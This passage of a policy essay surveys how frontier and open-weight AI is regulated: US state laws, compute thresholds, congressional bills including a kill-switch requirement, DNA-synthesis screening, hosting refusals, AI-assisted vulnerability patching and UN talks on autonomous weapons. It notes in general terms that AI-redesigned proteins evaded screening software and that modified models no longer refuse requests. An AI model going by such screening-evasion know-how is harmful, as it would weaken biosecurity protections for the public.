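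New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. The legislature's first version would have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul had the ban removed. Illinois has passed a comparable law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). It is the only one of the three states to require outside audits, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). A foreign company that sells access to its model in these states could lose that business if it broke the law, but one that only posts weights on a website may have no assets there for a state to seize.

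### Thresholds that miss cheap models

The laws use computing power and company size to pick out the developers that matter most. The table compares these laws with the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress.

| Law or bill | Training operations | Size of the developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | over 10^25 | any |
| SB 53 and RAISE, full duties | over 10^26 | revenue over $500 million in the previous year |
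| FRONTIER, large developers | over 10^26 | over 36 months, revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development |
| FRONTIER, very large developers | over 10^26 | over 36 months, revenue over $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development |

A strong open-weight model can fall below all of these thresholds. Training takes roughly 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. Many large models use only a small share of their parameters for each token. Suppose a model has 750 billion parameters but uses 40 billion for each token, and trains on 30 trillion tokens. That takes about 7.2 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU threshold and about a fourteenth of the American one. Reinforcement learning would add to the total, perhaps enough to cross the EU threshold.

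The revenue test also favours followers. Z.ai reported revenue of about $44 million for 2024, less than a tenth of California's threshold, though that figure has grown since. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post about the FRONTIER bill, points out that a test based only on revenue misses a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell yet. FRONTIER would cover that laboratory by counting its spending. It would still miss a follower that spends less than $1 billion, and the post estimates that only about five companies would be in the top tier.

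The bill's July text, published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), directs officials to consider improvements in algorithms when they review the thresholds, but allows them only to raise the thresholds. Officials would need to be able to lower them too, because better algorithms let developers reach a dangerous ability with less computing. The EU can raise or lower its own threshold.

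### Three bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI, but none had passed. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

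The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties and let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities. Most of it would take effect only after 18 months. At the rates measured in 2026, open-weight models could match today's frontier in half that time or less. The bill has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy. Another sponsor wanted to ensure that "Americans' safety never depends on a company's promise", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

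The July version of FRONTIER gives the most detail on how a regulator might work. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside organization with access to their unredacted records. If the organization found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could halt work on the model or its release. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90. Developers that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million a day.

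The same text partly closes a loophole that copies create. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people can get from "a source other than a foundation model", so a company could not excuse a dangerous answer by showing that a free model gives the same one. But another passage counts help with weapons as a risk only if it is "assistance that is not publicly available", and a company could argue that a free model makes such assistance public. Congress would need to make the two passages consistent.

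FRONTIER nominally covers foreign open-weight developers. It applies to anyone "operating in interstate or foreign commerce" and treats publishing weights as a change that may require a new risk assessment. But an American auditor would need access to a Chinese company's records, and SAFE's evaluators would need to work in its offices. According to the summary, FRONTIER's emergency orders apply to developers, so an American website that only hosts someone else's weights might not have to remove them.

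Two other bills would affect open weights more directly. A 2025 proposal from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would ban any release of a covered model, including an open-source release, unless its developer took part in a federal evaluation programme, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most advanced systems to keep the ability to suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). No developer can shut down a model on someone else's computer, so the act, read strictly, would stop American companies from publishing the weights of their most advanced models, while Chinese companies could continue to publish theirs.

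That would hurt research, because outside scientists need a model's weights to study how refusals form or to test whether retraining removes them. The compute thresholds protect most universities, which rarely train models that large, but they don't help those that want to study a large model a company may no longer publish.

Small companies complain instead that compliance takes a larger share of their revenue. A $2 million audit costs 4% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 million, but only 0.04% for one that takes in $5 billion. The policy writer Dean Ball objects in a draft federal statute that varied state rules on training and releasing models burden start-ups and open-source communities in particular. FRONTIER's tiers would partly address this, since only the largest companies would need continuous outside assessment. But any exemption for small developers would also cover a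 small follower with a dangerous model.

Anthropic supported all three state laws and wants Congress to go further. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft and proposes requiring tests by outsiders and letting the government block or reverse a release. Anthropic already does much of this testing, so it would spend less to comply with such a law than a rival that doesn't.

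### A federal review that exempts open weights

Until Congress acts, the main federal check on new models is a voluntary review. President Trump's June 2026 order lets the government examine some models up to 30 days before release. On 4 August the White House showed leading companies how the testing would work. Xinhua reported that it would apply only to closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, and that American open-weight models were exempt, at least until one of them made a breakthrough. The White House had still not published the rules in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

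The exemption for open-weight models is backwards in one respect, because nobody can recall the weights after release. The best American open-weight models were weaker than the closed ones in August, which is a better reason to exempt them than their openness. The rules as reported do not address Chinese open-weight models.

Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Big companies could therefore prepare for rules that smaller ones had never read.

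The government has also used existing law to restrict specific models. In June it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend foreign users' access to its Mythos and Fable 5 models. Anthropic then withdrew the models from everyone to avoid accidentally breaking the order, according to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. Customers could still download Chinese models. Senators warned in the Office of Sen. Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) that such unpredictable measures gave buyers more reason to adopt Chinese open-weight models. Schiff's MONITOR Act would replace these measures with a permanent licensing system, which would be more predictable but would still leave the Chinese models available.

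### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A would-be bioterrorist who gets instructions from an AI model still needs biological material. Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order, and those companies can check each order whichever model the customer used. The rules on chips in overseas data centres also control a scarce input, but they affect AI developers rather than the person planning an attack, whom DNA screening can reach.

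Screening usually goes as follows:

1. The company checks who the customer is and whether the customer belongs to a real laboratory or business.
2. Software compares the ordered sequence, and the proteins it could encode, with known sequences from dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins.
3. If there is a close match, a specialist decides whether the sequence is dangerous or only resembles something harmless.
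4. The company asks the customer what the DNA is for and whether the institution has approved the work.
5. It then fills the order or refuses it, keeps a record, and reports a suspicious customer to the authorities.

American rules on DNA screening have been unsettled since 2025. In 2024 the White House told researchers with federal funding to buy DNA only from companies that screen orders. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to replace that policy within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a replacement. Early in 2026 Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar proposed a law that would have the Commerce Department require screening regardless of who paid for the DNA. Private buyers could then still legally buy from a company that didn't screen.

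The European Commission proposed compulsory DNA screening in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act, which the European Parliament and the member states must still approve. China's Biosecurity Law of 2021 requires buyers to register certain sensitive equipment and biological materials, but doesn't itself explain how a seller should screen a DNA sequence. Several large manufacturers, including GenScript and BGI, which have major operations in China, screen voluntarily as members of an international industry group. This is a pledge, and a competitor that skips the checks can undercut them on price.

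Even companies that screen DNA orders miss some. In an FBI-approved test, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed disguised orders for harmless fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 companies filled them. Screening software has commonly checked only longer sequences, and a company can't see what a customer has bought from its rivals. Some laboratories also make short pieces of DNA on their own machines, so no outside seller sees the request.

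AI can redesign a dangerous protein until it no longer closely resembles any known sequence, which creates another gap in screening. In October 2025 researchers led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that screening software missed many such designs. After an update, the software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The researchers did not make the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the missed versions would have been harmful. Screening still has an advantage, because one update protected every company that installed it, whichever AI model a customer had used.

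### What hosts and buyers can refuse

Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, observes in *Import AI 465* that most AI policy assumes a small number of companies that can check their users and filter requests. He thinks that assumption fails once people can download powerful models. But most people get those models from a few large websites and cloud companies, which can refuse to carry them.

Hosting sites have sometimes blocked or removed models. In 2022 Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on an internet forum full of abuse. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models made to depict real people, after pressure from payment companies. By July users had copied more than 5,000 of the removed models to Hugging Face, according to the technology site 404 Media. Casual users may not have followed them there. Hugging Face also hosts many language models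 that people have modified to stop refusing requests.

A cloud company has more control, because it runs the model and can screen each request. Microsoft offered DeepSeek's R1 to cloud customers in January 2025, but four months later its president, Brad Smith, told senators that Microsoft employees could not use DeepSeek's own app, because of worries about propaganda and data stored in China. A cloud company could also refuse to run any strong model without filters. An attacker could rent plain servers instead, but would need more skill to set up the model.

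When public buyers have refused products, they have mostly done so to protect their own data. Australia's government banned DeepSeek's products from its devices in February 2025, and Texas and New York State issued similar bans. Governments could also refuse to buy from AI companies that fail safeguard tests, or to buy robots and drones that lack certain limits. If the contracts were large enough, this would give followers a commercial reason to build safeguards. It would have little effect on a developer that gives its model away and sells nothing to governments.

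### Repairing software before copies arrive

A defender who gets a strong model early can use it to find software flaws before attackers have anything similar. The defender confirms that a flaw is real and reports it privately to the software's maintainer, who publishes a fix. Once users install the fix, an attacker whose model finds the same flaw can't use it against them.

Anthropic organized its restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 around this idea. Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation were among the first partners, and more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software got access. Anthropic offered $100 million in model credits. At the announcement, it said that over 99% of the flaws it had found were still unfixed.

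Finding flaws proved much faster than repairing them. In one search of open-source software, specialists checked 1,752 reports that Mythos Preview had rated as serious, and confirmed 1,094 of them. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75 (14%). Many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers, who can't review reports as fast as an AI model writes them.

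The open-weight GLM-5.3 was out by September, about five months after the announcement. At the pace of those first weeks, maintainers would have fixed a little under half of the 530 flaws by then. That estimate is crude because many of the reports were new in May and maintainers may have sped up later. Volunteers also had less help than large companies such as Apple and Google, which have their own security staff.

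The method worked well for Firefox. In a single April release, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Firefox normally updates itself, so most users probably had the fixes long before GLM-5.3 appeared. But GLM-5.3 later turned newer fixes into working attacks before those fixes reached users. Mozilla's early access didn't protect users from that kind of attack, and Mozilla would have to deliver fixes faster to prevent it.

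Hospitals and factories often wait months to install an update because they can't risk stopping a machine, and some old devices never receive one. Anthropic's count of fixes doesn't include installation, so the share of users who were safe by September was probably lower than the share of flaws maintainers had repaired. The case for gaining time therefore depends on spending some of the money on repairs and installation as well as on better models for finding flaws.

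### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Countries find it even harder to agree on common rules for weapons, because the largest producers can refuse to take part. On 21 November 2026, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty, agreed in Geneva to develop rules within two years for weapons that operate with little or no human oversight. They left open whether the rules would be legally binding, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026).

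About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and Russia's objections to the procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. All 128 members have to agree on a text, so any one can block it. The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the deal a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks. One diplomat who supported new laws said the outcome was "disappointing but could have been much worse".

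Some observers want willing countries to negotiate outside the convention. Supporters of a landmine ban did this and got a treaty in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have since decided to leave it because of the threat from Russia. If the main military powers stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, it could still influence what other countries buy, but it would not bind the armies most likely to use such weapons in large numbers.

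Even a binding treaty might not cover the cases that worried the robot makers. The Geneva talks concern weapons that identify and attack targets with some degree of autonomy, so a gun mounted on a robot could remain legal if a person aims and fires it. The US Marines fired the rocket launcher on their robot dog by remote control, and people steer most of the cheap attack drones in Ukraine. National or state laws, such as the bill in Massachusetts, would have to deal with private owners who arm robots.
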